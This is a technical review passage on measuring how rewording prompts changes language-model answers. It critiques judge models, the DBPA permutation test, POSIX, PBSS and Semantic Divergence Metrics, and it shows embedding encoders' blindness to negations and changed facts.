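A judge that accepts every phrasing of a correct answer might also accept answers that differ in ways that matter. To test their judge, Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same accuracies, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.95. The standard deviations were also close, except for Gemini's own answers, where the standard deviation was 0.020 with Gemini as the judge and 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini. They also had people mark 600 answers per benchmark (50 questions under all 12 templates), and the majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. The judge is therefore unlikely to have concealed many changes from right to wrong.

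The averages concealed changes on individual questions. People's verdicts were the same under all 12 templates for 73 per cent of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates have minimal impact. For the other 27 per cent, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. That share was 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 14 per cent (seven of fifty questions) on ARC-Challenge, where people marked answers from Gemma-2.

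This is compatible with Gemma-2's tiny standard deviation of 0.005. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which 860 answers never change and the other 140 are each right under half of the templates, independently of one another. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{1000} \approx 0.006$$

because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Someone choosing between models can ignore this variation. For someone who asks a single question, one answer in seven depends on the template. Some of these changes may not be due to the template at all, since Hua and colleagues relied on greedy decoding to make the outputs deterministic, and three of the models ran on commercial servers. Separating the two requires repeated runs of each prompt as a baseline.

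A verdict of right or wrong also discards information, whether a person or a model gives it. Twelve different wrong answers score the same as one wrong answer given twelve times. The GPQA judge was told to ignore all explanation, so a template that made a model's reasoning worse without changing its final choice would not have affected the score. Longer texts carry a further risk because judge models tend to overlook omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes. If rewording a prompt led a model to leave out a patient's allergy, such a judge might well pass both the original note and the one missing the allergy.

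The judge is itself a language model with a prompt. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) questions the common assumption that its verdicts are reproducible at temperature 0. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports figures for one judge, which sorted research questions into categories. Two reruns at temperature 0 agreed with the original on 97 and 93 per cent of outcome labels, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 and 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68. Replacing the category names with neutral codes, while keeping every definition word for word, lowered kappa to 0.57, and the judge never used one of the codes.

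## Testing whether a reworded prompt changes the distribution of answers

Two runs of the same prompt can give different answers, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that a rewording had an effect. Stronger evidence would be a change in how often the model gives each answer. In December 2024, Rauba and colleagues proposed distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), which uses a hypothesis test to check for such a change. The null hypothesis is that the original and reworded prompts have the same output distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

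Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) published a revised version of DBPA at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. The revised version describes the test differently and adds several experiments.

### How DBPA works

The user samples $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to the original prompt and $k$ answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ to the perturbed one. The similarity $s$ of two answers is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The user then collects two sets of similarities:

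$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j) : 1 \le i, j \le k\}$$

$P_0$ contains the similarities between pairs of original answers, and $P_1$ contains the similarities between each original answer and each new one. With twenty answers per prompt, $P_0$ has 190 values and $P_1$ has 400. If the rewording has no effect, the two sets should differ only by chance. The effect size $\omega$ is the JS divergence between $P_0$ and $P_1$, so it compares two distributions of similarities, not the two output distributions themselves.

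To obtain a p-value, the ICML version pools all $2k$ answers, divides them at random into two groups of $k$, and recomputes $P_0$, $P_1$ and $\omega$ as if these groups were the original and new answers. After $B$ random divisions, of which $c$ gave an $\omega$ at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

This procedure, a permutation test, requires no further calls to the model.

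### The "Act as" experiment

Rauba and colleagues asked a model a healthcare question, then asked it again with an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" in front. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and the four other roles to change them. The first version reported this pattern for GPT-3.5, and the ICML version extended the experiment to nine models. The table gives $\omega$ for four of them, with a dagger where p < 0.05. These results use OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, except in the last column, which comes from a repeat with an encoder called Jasper. (The ada-002 values in that repeat are the same as those for GPT-3.5, so it presumably used the same answers.)

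| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-3.5, Jasper encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 † | 0.07 † |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 † | 0.03 † |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 † | 0.05 † |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 † |
| Comedian | 0.32 † | 0.24 | 0.36 † | 0.23 | 0.36 † |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 † | 0.31 † | 0.18 | 0.04 † |
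| Reviewer for a machine-learning conference | 0.28 † | 0.28 † | 0.30 † | 0.19 | 0.14 † |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 † | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.48 † |

For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but other roles did in five of eight cases. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models lack this pattern and are less robust. However, Llama-3.1-8B has the same pattern as GPT-3.5. In the other six small models, medical roles had a significant effect in 7 of 24 cases and other roles in 3 of 24. Two of these models had no significant results at all, which could mean that their answers were stable or that they varied too much for the test to detect an effect.

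The last column suggests that the medical roles did affect GPT-3.5 and that the test with ada-002 missed it. All eight roles were significant with Jasper and with two other encoders. Replacing the JS divergence with the energy distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, also made all eight significant. The medical roles had much smaller effects than the comedian and the child. A small effect is plausible, since a model told to act as a doctor might reasonably stop advising the user to see one. For the medical roles, significance therefore depended on the distance measure, although Rauba and colleagues describe the significance results as consistent across measures.

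Rauba and colleagues also conclude that changes are harder to detect in longer prompts. With 600-token prompts, the nurse, practitioner and supervisor roles were significant, while the comedian and robot were not. At 800 and 900 tokens, no role was significant.

Running many tests produces some false alarms. Among the 72 combinations of role and model, three or four would be significant by chance even if no role had any effect. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With eight roles it would be 0.00625, and at least two of GPT-3.5's three significant results would no longer count. The problem grows with the number of changes tested, and would be severe for a separate test of every token in a long prompt. (How outputs depend on each input token is the subject of a follow-up by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), *Visualizing token importance for black-box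 language models*.)

The ICML version also tested whether DBPA could separate meaningful changes from irrelevant ones. The prompts described patients and asked for recommendations on cardiovascular disease. Control changes, such as a new name, should have made no difference. Target changes, such as a different diabetes status, moved the patient to another risk level and should have changed the advice. Rauba and colleagues varied the significance threshold to calculate how well the p-values separated the two types of change. Their conference poster reports an area under the curve of 0.65 for Mistral 7B, the best of the models, and 0.43 for the worst, where 0.5 is chance. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected 23 per cent of target changes for Mistral and 4 per cent for GPT-3.5.

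Rauba and colleagues treat these figures as properties of the models, but the figures also depend on the test. The p-values can't show whether GPT-3.5 ignored the patient's diabetes or changed one item in a long list of advice without much effect on the embedding.

### Why a sampled divergence is rarely zero

Suppose a model answers A or B with equal probability, and someone collects two sets of ten answers to the same prompt. The two sets contain the same number of As only 18 per cent of the time. In all other cases the JS divergence between the observed frequencies is above zero. Because the divergence can't be negative, these errors don't cancel when averaged over many questions.

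The size of this bias is easy to estimate when each outcome occurs reasonably often. For two similar distributions, the JS divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{8}\sum_x (P(x)-Q(x))^2/P(x)$. With $n$ answers per prompt, chance alone gives each squared difference an average of $2P(x)(1-P(x))/n$. For $K$ possible outcomes, the average divergence with no real change is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JS}] \approx \frac{K-1}{4n}$$

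in nats. This is 0.025 for two outcomes and ten answers per prompt, and 0.0025 for a hundred. The bias is greatest for free text. In Nicholson's runs at temperature 0.7 nearly every answer was a new text, so two batches from one unchanged prompt would have a JS divergence over strings close to its maximum of log 2.

DBPA reduces the answers to similarities, but its effect size, $\omega$, has the same bias. In the first version, Rauba and colleagues also tested paraphrased prompts on nine models, and the average $\omega$ for each model was between 0.22 and 0.29. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.22, and 5 per cent of the paraphrases were significant, as expected if none had any effect. A value of about 0.2 may therefore represent no change, at least with this encoder and number of samples. $\omega$ also depends on how the calculation groups nearby similarities. Without grouping, hardly any value would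 occur in both $P_0$ and $P_1$, so the divergence would be near its maximum.

The bias doesn't invalidate the p-value, because the randomly divided groups have it too. To get a usable effect size, one could subtract the average $\omega$ of the random divisions from the observed $\omega$.

In the same experiment, the share of significant paraphrases ranged from 5 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 45 per cent for MagicPrompt, a model built to write prompts for an image generator. The trend that Rauba and colleagues see towards greater robustness in more advanced models is weak, because GPT-4's share was 15 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 points, and GPT-2, released in 2019, had a lower share than the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

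### Permuting answers or similarities

The first version of DBPA describes a p-value based on permuted versions of $P_0$ and $P_1$, and assumes exchangeability "in the similarity space". Values are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Taken literally, this means shuffling the similarities themselves between $P_0$ and $P_1$, which does not give valid p-values.

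The similarities are not independent, because many of them involve the same answer. With twenty answers per prompt, each new answer is used in twenty of the similarities in $P_1$ and none in $P_0$. One unusual new answer lowers all twenty, but shuffling treats them as twenty independent observations.

For example, suppose both prompts lead to answer A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and let the similarity be 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. By chance, the original set of twenty contains one B and the new set contains four. The answers then differ in 10 per cent of the pairs in $P_0$ and 23 per cent of those in $P_1$. Shuffling the 590 similarities almost never produces a divergence this large (p < 0.001), but dividing the 40 answers at random does so 17 per cent of the time. Over all possible samples, shuffling similarities with a threshold of 0.05 would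 report a change in roughly 40 per cent of cases, although there is none. Collecting more answers makes this worse, since doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the number of similarities.

The ICML version corrects the description. In it, Rauba and colleagues permute the answers and write that permuting similarity scores would not guarantee exchangeability because the scores are correlated. If the two prompts have the same output distribution and the answers are independent, every division of the pooled answers is equally likely, so the p-value is valid for any encoder, any $k$ and any choice of $\omega$. Independence can fail in practice. If all the original answers were collected on Monday and all the new ones on Tuesday, an unannounced model update overnight will look like an effect of the wording. Alternating between the two prompts reduces this risk.

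It is unclear which procedure produced the published numbers. An appendix to the first version already describes drawing from the pooled answers, which contradicts the main text. Both versions compare eight models' answers with GPT-4's, and each of the eight p-values is the same in both versions to two decimals. Either the original calculations already permuted the answers, or the later version kept the old results.

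The test found no significant difference between GPT-4 and either GPT-2 (p = 0.10) or MagicPrompt (p = 0.37), which is odd because a reader could probably tell either model from GPT-4 after one answer. The result is better evidence that the test was weak than that the models are similar, and Rauba and colleagues note that it depends on the number of samples.

### A change that DBPA cannot detect

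A valid p-value limits false alarms, but the test can still miss a real change. Suppose the answers to the original prompt split evenly between A and B, and all answers to the new prompt are A. Half of the pairs of original answers are identical, and so are half of the pairs that combine an original answer with a new one. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are therefore the same, and with many samples $\omega$ approaches zero, even though the new prompt never produces B.

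If the original prompt produces ten As and ten Bs and the reworded prompt produces twenty As, permuting the answers gives a p-value of about 0.72. Fisher's exact test, a standard test that compares the counts of A and B directly, gives 0.0004.

The problem is not limited to this example. If A has probability $p$ under the original prompt and $q$ under the new one, the share of identical pairs is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ in $P_0$ and $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ in $P_1$. The difference between the two is

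$$(2p - 1)(p - q)$$

which is zero when the prompts have the same distribution, but also whenever $p$ is one half, whatever $q$ may be. The same happens with any number of answers if they are equally likely under the original prompt and equally dissimilar to one another. DBPA is therefore weakest where the model is most undecided, and these are the questions where a rewording most easily changes the answer.

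DBPA's result can depend on which prompt is treated as the original, even though the JS divergence is symmetric. If the original answers are all A and the new ones split evenly between A and B, the answers match in every pair in $P_0$ but in only half of those in $P_1$, so the change is easy to detect. If the prompts are swapped, the answers match in half the pairs in both, so DBPA can miss a rewording that makes a model more certain.

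Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores, and that a non-significant result doesn't prove the distributions identical. They interpret such a result as no detectable shift in meaning. But A and B in the example may have opposite meanings, and DBPA would miss the change even with an encoder that separates them perfectly, because it never uses the similarities among the new answers. These are all 1, while the similarities among the original answers average one half. The standard energy distance includes the similarities among the new answers and would detect the change.

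### Comparing the likelihood of the same answer

*POSIX*, the prompt sensitivity index from earlier in 2024, avoids both the sampling bias and this blind spot by using token probabilities. It starts from $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with the same intent and the answer $y_j$ that the model gives to each. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)|}{L_j}$$

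where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$. Each term measures how much the probability of an answer changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Dividing by the length makes short and long answers more comparable, and the index for a dataset is the average of $\psi$ over its sets of prompts.

If all the prompts have the same output distribution, every term is zero, so $\psi$ is zero and needs no correction for chance. In the A/B example, the new prompt produces answer A with probability 1, and the original produces it with probability one half. This gives a term of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while DBPA detects no difference. The index also measures changes in confidence when the text stays the same. For example, if two prompts both produce the one-token answer A, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70, $\psi$ is 0.35.

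POSIX is related to the KL divergence. If $y_j$ is a random sample from the model's output distribution for $x_j$, the log of $P(y_j \mid x_j)/P(y_j \mid x_i)$ is a single-sample estimate of the KL divergence between the output distributions for $x_j$ and $x_i$. POSIX takes the absolute value of this log ratio, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling, so before the division by length the index is on average at least as large as the KL divergence.

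The study computed the index for eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, changing the template had the largest effect, with values from 0.81 to 1.67. Spelling errors gave values from 0.07 to 0.53, and paraphrases from 0.11 to 0.83. Llama-2-7B scored 1.12 with new templates, which means that the probability of an answer typically changed by a factor of about three per token. For open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect in six of the eight models. Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) did not reliably lower sensitivity, but adding even one worked example to the prompt nearly always did.

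Part of the template effect may come from changes in the form of the answers rather than their meaning. In the earlier example, a new template changed the probabilities of "Paris" and "It is Paris" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. If these answers have one and three tokens and each prompt produces its more probable answer, $\psi$ is 1.46, as high as many of the template values on MMLU, although the meaning has not changed. Hua and colleagues' later results with a judge model give reason to worry about this for multiple-choice questions. DBPA addresses the problem by comparing embeddings, and it also works without token probabilities, but unlike $\psi$, its measured distance is not guaranteed to be exactly zero when the answer distribution doesn't change.

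### Significant differences and large ones

Rewording a prompt almost always changes the model's probabilities, if only slightly, so the hypothesis that two prompts have exactly the same output distribution is rarely true. A test that can detect the change will reject this hypothesis given enough answers, so a small p-value may be due more to the number of samples than to the effect of the rewording.

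Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, writing his initials as "RA" or "R.A.". One description of the experiment also has "a great man" instead of "great" in the second version, so the dots may not be the only difference. The model answered each version 168,700 times, saying yes 87.0 per cent of the time to one and 94.8 per cent to the other, and the p-value was practically zero. An eight-point gap is not trivial, and about 210 answers per prompt would usually be enough to detect it. But with 168,700, even a 0.3-point gap would usually be significant.

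Acharyya and colleagues call such findings statistically but not operationally significant. Their solution is to replace the single original prompt with a set of wordings that the user regards as equivalent. They estimate the probability of a yes for $m$ of these wordings and for the new prompt, and compute

$$T = \min_{j} |\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}'|$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the estimate for wording $j$ and $\hat{p}'$ the estimate for the new prompt. The test reports a change only if $T$ exceeds a threshold, that is, if the new prompt is far from every equivalent wording in the sample. For the question about Fisher, they used 72 wordings with variations such as "Professor" and "worked as a". The test then seldom reported a change for "R.A.", but it still often did when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician". In one run, the threshold was 8.5 percentage points.

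The method handles only yes-or-no answers so far, and it is expensive. The experiment required about 24 million answers, which took 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the probabilities of a yes are spread evenly across the equivalent wordings, but Acharyya and colleagues found that they were not.

Paraphrases can also serve as a baseline for edits that change the meaning on purpose. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9 per cent of them, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it in 14.1 per cent. The rates are similar, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

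Their main test computes the JS or KL divergence between the probabilities of the answer options before and after each edit. For each question, they subtract the divergence caused by a paraphrase that changes a similar share of tokens, then test whether the average difference is above zero. When they applied the test to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The test did detect a small gender effect when models inferred people's occupations from biographies, so it is sensitive enough to find some effects. Divergences were far more sensitive than counts of changed answers, because a drop in the top option's probability from 0.95 to 0.85 changes the divergence but not the answer.

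Yang and colleagues also used a simpler baseline, an irrelevant sentence placed before the prompt. The "Act as" experiment has no such control, so even its significant results don't show whether the role itself changed the answers or any added sentence would have done so.

A less demanding alternative is to decide in advance how much variation is acceptable. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models on how unusual their invented alien creatures are, treats two wordings of its prompt as equivalent if the models rank in nearly the same order under both (a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9) and their mean scores change by no more than 10 per cent of the scale on average. An individual model's score can still change much more than the average. One model had a mean score of 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the five paraphrases.

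## Measuring drift between answers with sentence embeddings

DBPA uses sentence embeddings to test whether rewording a prompt changed the answers at all. Two other measures from 2025 use embeddings to quantify the change. Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS) is the distance between a model's answers to different wordings of the same request. Semantic Divergence Metrics (SDM) mainly compare the answers with the prompts to detect made-up answers. Both assume that the reworded prompts mean the same thing and that the distance between embeddings reflects a difference in content.

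### Prompt-Based Semantic Shift

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, define the drift between the answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ to two prompts as the cosine distance

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(s(y_i), s(y_j)\big)$$

where $s(y)$ is the embedding of answer $y$. Averaging over all pairs of prompts in a set gives the mean drift for that set.

The prompts covered ten tasks, such as explaining unclear boundaries in an MRI scan, appealing a grade and justifying a reimbursement. Each task had five sets of 15 prompt variants, or 750 prompts in all. Li and colleagues ran the prompts at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3 and embedded the answers with MiniLM-L6, MiniLM-L12 and MPNet, three encoders from the same software library. They describe the experiment as comparing five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they later added others and give results for nine.

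| Model | Parameters | Mean drift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | undisclosed | 0.422 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.427 | 0.103 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 0.453 | 0.115 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 7 billion | 0.462 | 0.115 |
| MythoMax-13B | 13 billion | 0.464 | 0.117 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 0.583 | 0.129 |
| SmolLM-360M | 0.36 billion | 0.588 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.76 billion | 0.635 | 0.094 |
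| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 0.650 | 0.103 |

Li and colleagues interpret the gap in mean drift between 0.464 and 0.583 as a phase boundary between instruction-tuned models and older ones. However, the individual scores overlap, with a quarter of OpenChat's above 0.550 and a quarter of Phi-2's below 0.489. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo also have no instruction tuning, so they tend to continue a prompt instead of answering it, and their high drift may show only that they were not doing the task. The strongest model in the table is GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the results include no current commercial system.

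The largest omission is a baseline of repeated answers to the same prompt. Half of the PBSS answers were generated at temperature 1.3, so some of GPT-3.5's score of 0.422 is due to sampling, but we can't tell how much without that baseline. Subtracting the average distance between repeated answers to one prompt from the score would estimate the effect of wording.

### How far the three encoders agree

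Li and colleagues report that the models ranked in a consistent order across all three encoders. They also compared the nine models' scores with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of values come from the same distribution. The differences were highly significant for every encoder at both temperatures.

The results were less clear for similar models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and MythoMax-13B at temperature 0.2, no single encoder gave a significant difference (p = 0.095, 0.24 and 0.11), but combining the encoders gave p = 0.01. The combined test probably counts each answer three times, because each model has 300 scores, which matches 50 prompt sets × two temperatures × three encoders. Three embeddings of one answer are not independent observations, so treating them as independent makes the combined p-values too small.

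Li and colleagues' heatmaps of the drift between each pair of prompts showed different patterns depending on the encoder. PBSS may therefore be adequate for ranking models but less so for finding the particular wording that makes a model's answers drift. Agreement between the encoders is also weak evidence that they measure content, because they were built in similar ways and may miss the same differences.

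### Semantic Divergence Metrics

*Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection* (Halperin, 2025) presents Semantic Divergence Metrics (SDM) to detect confabulations, defined as answers that are incorrect and arbitrary relative to the prompt. Semantic entropy measures how much meaning varies among answers to one fixed prompt. SDM extends it by using paraphrases of the prompt and comparing the answers with the prompts.

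The user writes $M$ paraphrases of a prompt and samples $N$ answers to each. A program splits all prompts and answers into sentences and embeds each sentence with an encoder called Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It then sorts prompt and answer sentences together into clusters, which Halperin calls topics. For paraphrase $m$, let $P_m$ be the share of its sentences in each topic and $A_m$ the share of the answer sentences in each topic. The first component of the score is the average JS divergence between the two:

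$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{JS}(P_m, A_m)$$

Halperin uses base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is 1. The second component, $W$, is the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of all prompt sentences and those of all answer sentences. It uses the Euclidean distance between embeddings and ignores the topics. The final score is

$$S_H = \frac{0.7\,D_{\mathrm{JS}} + 0.3\,W}{H(P)}$$

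where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the topics across all prompt sentences. The division is meant to make simple and complex prompts more comparable. Halperin also reports a separate score, the KL divergence of the prompt topics from the answer topics, written KL(Answer || Prompt) and again divided by $H(P)$. It is high when the answers contain topics that are rare or absent in the prompt, and Halperin calls this "semantic exploration".

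The experiments used one model, gpt-4o, and seven prompts, with ten paraphrases per prompt and four answers per paraphrase.

| Prompt | $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ | $W$ | $S_H$ | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble telescope, 150 words | 0.449 | 0.816 | 0.292 | 7.15 |
| Plot of *Hamlet* | 0.485 | 0.878 | 0.330 | 5.14 |
| Invented ethical dilemma | 0.663 | 0.850 | 0.592 | 19.56 |
| Hubble telescope, 100 words | 0.233 | 0.667 | 0.195 | 1.72 |
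| Keynes compared with Hayek | 0.168 | 0.671 | 0.142 | 0.86 |
| Trends in AI | 0.120 | 0.742 | 0.160 | 0.03 |
| Particle physics and Baroque music | 0.094 | 0.728 | 0.110 | 0.02 |

The first three prompts allowed increasing creative freedom, and $S_H$ rose as Halperin had predicted. For the last prompt, Halperin asked how quantum chromodynamics, a twentieth-century theory of particle physics, had influenced eighteenth-century Baroque music. Any sincere-sounding answer had to be invented, yet this prompt had the lowest $S_H$. Halperin concludes that the framework measures semantic instability, not factual correctness.

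The two Hubble prompts are requests for similar summaries of the same subject, but the longer one has an $S_H$ 50 per cent higher and a KL score four times as high. Part of the reason may be how the calculation handles missing topics. KL is infinite if the answers contain a topic that the prompt lacks. Halperin's values are all finite, so the program presumably assigns missing topics a tiny probability instead of zero, and the result depends on that probability. If half of the answer sentences are on a missing topic, that topic contributes about 9.5 bits when the probability is one in a million and 16 bits when it is one in ten billion. Pooling the sentences of all ten paraphrases supplies some of the missing topics. The KL divergence from the pooled sentences is 0.52 for the longer Hubble prompt and 9.16 for *Hamlet*, which reverses their order in the table.

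The weights also depend on the prompts. Halperin chose 0.7 and 0.3 so that the JS term would supply about 60 per cent of the score on average, and reports that both sets of prompts led to nearly the same weights. In the published values, however, the JS term supplies 59 per cent of the score for the first three prompts but only 33 per cent for the other four, which would need a JS weight of about 0.87 to reach 60 per cent.

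### Distance from the prompt and variation between answers

Halperin describes $S_H$ as a measure of instability across paraphrases, but both of its components compare answers with prompts rather than with each other. If all forty answers to a prompt were identical but covered topics the prompt did not mention, $S_H$ would be high. If half the answers gave 1990 as the year of Hubble's launch and half gave 1986, the sentences would probably fall in the same topic and the contradiction would barely affect the score.

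The average distance over paraphrases does not measure variation either. Ten JS divergences of 0.4 have the same mean as five of 0.1 and five of 0.7, although the divergence depends on the wording only in the second case. The Wasserstein distance can rise when the answers are more spread out, but it also rises when they are all equally far from the prompts. To measure instability separately, one could report the spread of the ten JS divergences or compare answers to different paraphrases directly, as PBSS does.

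A correct answer can be far from its prompt simply because it contains more information. Suppose someone asks "What causes tides?" and a model gives a correct answer of five sentences. Two are about the Moon's gravity, and one each about the Earth's rotation, the Sun and the shape of coastlines. Suppose also that the question falls in the same topic as the two sentences about the Moon, and that each of the other sentences has its own topic. The topic shares are then (1, 0, 0, 0) for the question and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for the answer, and the JS divergence is

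$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.7} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.6\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right) \approx 0.40$$

This is more than four times the value for the Baroque music prompt. If the model had replied "The wind causes tides" and this sentence had fallen in the same topic as the question, the JS divergence would have been zero.

The other two formulas fail for such a short question. KL(Answer || Prompt) is infinite unless every topic is given a minimum probability, because the question lacks three of the answer's topics. If every paraphrase of the question falls in one topic, $H(P)$ is zero, so calculating $S_H$ requires dividing by zero. Halperin's prompts all have several sentences with detailed instructions, which avoids this problem but makes them unlike most questions people use to test factual accuracy.

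### The Semantic Box

Halperin combines $S_H$ and the KL score into a four-way classification called the Semantic Box and illustrates each class with one of the seven prompts.

| | Low $S_H$ | High $S_H$ |
|---|---|---|
| **High KL score** | Faithful interpretation (*Hamlet*: 0.330, 5.14) | Creative generation (ethical dilemma: 0.592, 19.56) |
| **Low KL score** | Convergent response, either trivial or a confident hallucination (Baroque music: 0.110, 0.02) | Faithful factual recall (100-word Hubble: 0.195, 1.72) |

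The lower row is based on the idea that a truthful summary varies a little because it draws on many facts, while a model that has made something up may repeat the same template every time. Confident confabulation would then produce unusually low scores on both axes.

Halperin gives no numerical thresholds, and no threshold for $S_H$ could produce this table, because the *Hamlet* prompt counts as low at 0.330 while the Hubble prompt counts as high at 0.195. Any threshold between 1.72 and 5.14 for the KL score fits the four examples, but it would put the 150-word Hubble prompt in the upper row with *Hamlet* and the 100-word one in the lower row.

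The class for confident confabulation is based on a single, odd prompt. It combined a question about physics and Baroque music with an instruction to supply a fictional name for the leading researcher and a year between 1700 and 1780. A model that complied was following instructions, and it might behave differently when it invents an answer to a sincere question.

Halperin acknowledges that correct answers to easy questions belong to the same class. A model that always gives "Paris" as the capital of France is stable and adds nothing beyond the question. Halperin suggests asking a second model whether the prompt is trivial, as opposed to complex or nonsensical. The second model, not the divergence, would then distinguish the correct answer from the confabulation.

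Halperin also concludes that a fixed threshold for all kinds of prompt is not feasible, and that users would need labelled examples from their own field to calibrate the scores. He leaves a larger test on the TruthfulQA and HaluEval benchmarks for future work. The paper uses seven prompts and has no labelled set of right and wrong answers, so it reports no AUROC or other estimate of how well the Semantic Box detects errors.

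### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

A change in the answers counts as instability only if the request stayed the same. Li and colleagues open with two supposedly equivalent prompts. One asks for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician, and the other asks the model to walk a medical trainee through the scan. A good model should answer these differently, because the first asks for brevity and the second for a step-by-step explanation.

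Some test prompts change the tone or place the task in a new scenario, and others are "broken prompts", with malformed or compressed text. One of the ten tasks is explaining the effects of climate change in different registers. A model that adapts its tone as requested gets a higher drift score, so it looks less stable than one that ignores the request.

Li and colleagues checked the prompts by reading them, applying syntax rules and requiring a minimum MPNet similarity. Halperin reports no check of the paraphrases.

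A similarity threshold alone is a poor safeguard, because encoders can rate a sentence as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine encoders rated its negation as more similar to it than a paraphrase that people had judged almost equivalent, and the ninth rated the two as equally similar.

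Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, using ten encoders, including MPNet. A program negated the first sentence of each pair. For pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the encoders on average placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair in about 23 per cent of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so in 52 per cent of cases. A similarity threshold low enough to admit most real paraphrases would therefore also admit many sentences with the opposite meaning.

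Manual review should catch an outright negation in a prompt, so this is unlikely to have ruined the PBSS test set. But using MPNet makes the check less independent, because MPNet is also one of the encoders used to score the answers. It will tend to miss the same kinds of differences in meaning in both the prompts and the answers.

### Answers that differ only in a number or a negation

Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge with "The bridge can carry 4 tonnes" and, when the question is reworded, with "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes". A second model answers "The bridge can carry 4 tonnes" and then "Vehicles weighing up to four tonnes may cross". The first model has contradicted itself, but its answers share almost every word. PBSS would rank the second model as more consistent only if the encoder gave the difference in the number more weight than the difference in wording.

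Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested this trade-off with 8,327 short texts. A language model wrote two versions of each. One changed a fact, such as beryllium instead of magnesium, but was otherwise nearly identical, and the other kept all the facts but changed the style. A general-purpose encoder with 80 million parameters placed the version with the changed fact closer to the original in 99.58 per cent of cases. That version's mean cosine similarity to the original was 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrite. The corresponding PBSS drift was 0.008 for changing a fact and 0.173 for changing the style, about twenty times as large.

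The comparison is not entirely fair, because the faithful rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. The gap in similarity averaged 0.165 overall but 0.119 for the quarter of rewrites that had grown least, so length explains part of it. Rewrites in that quarter could still be up to three and a half times as long as the originals.

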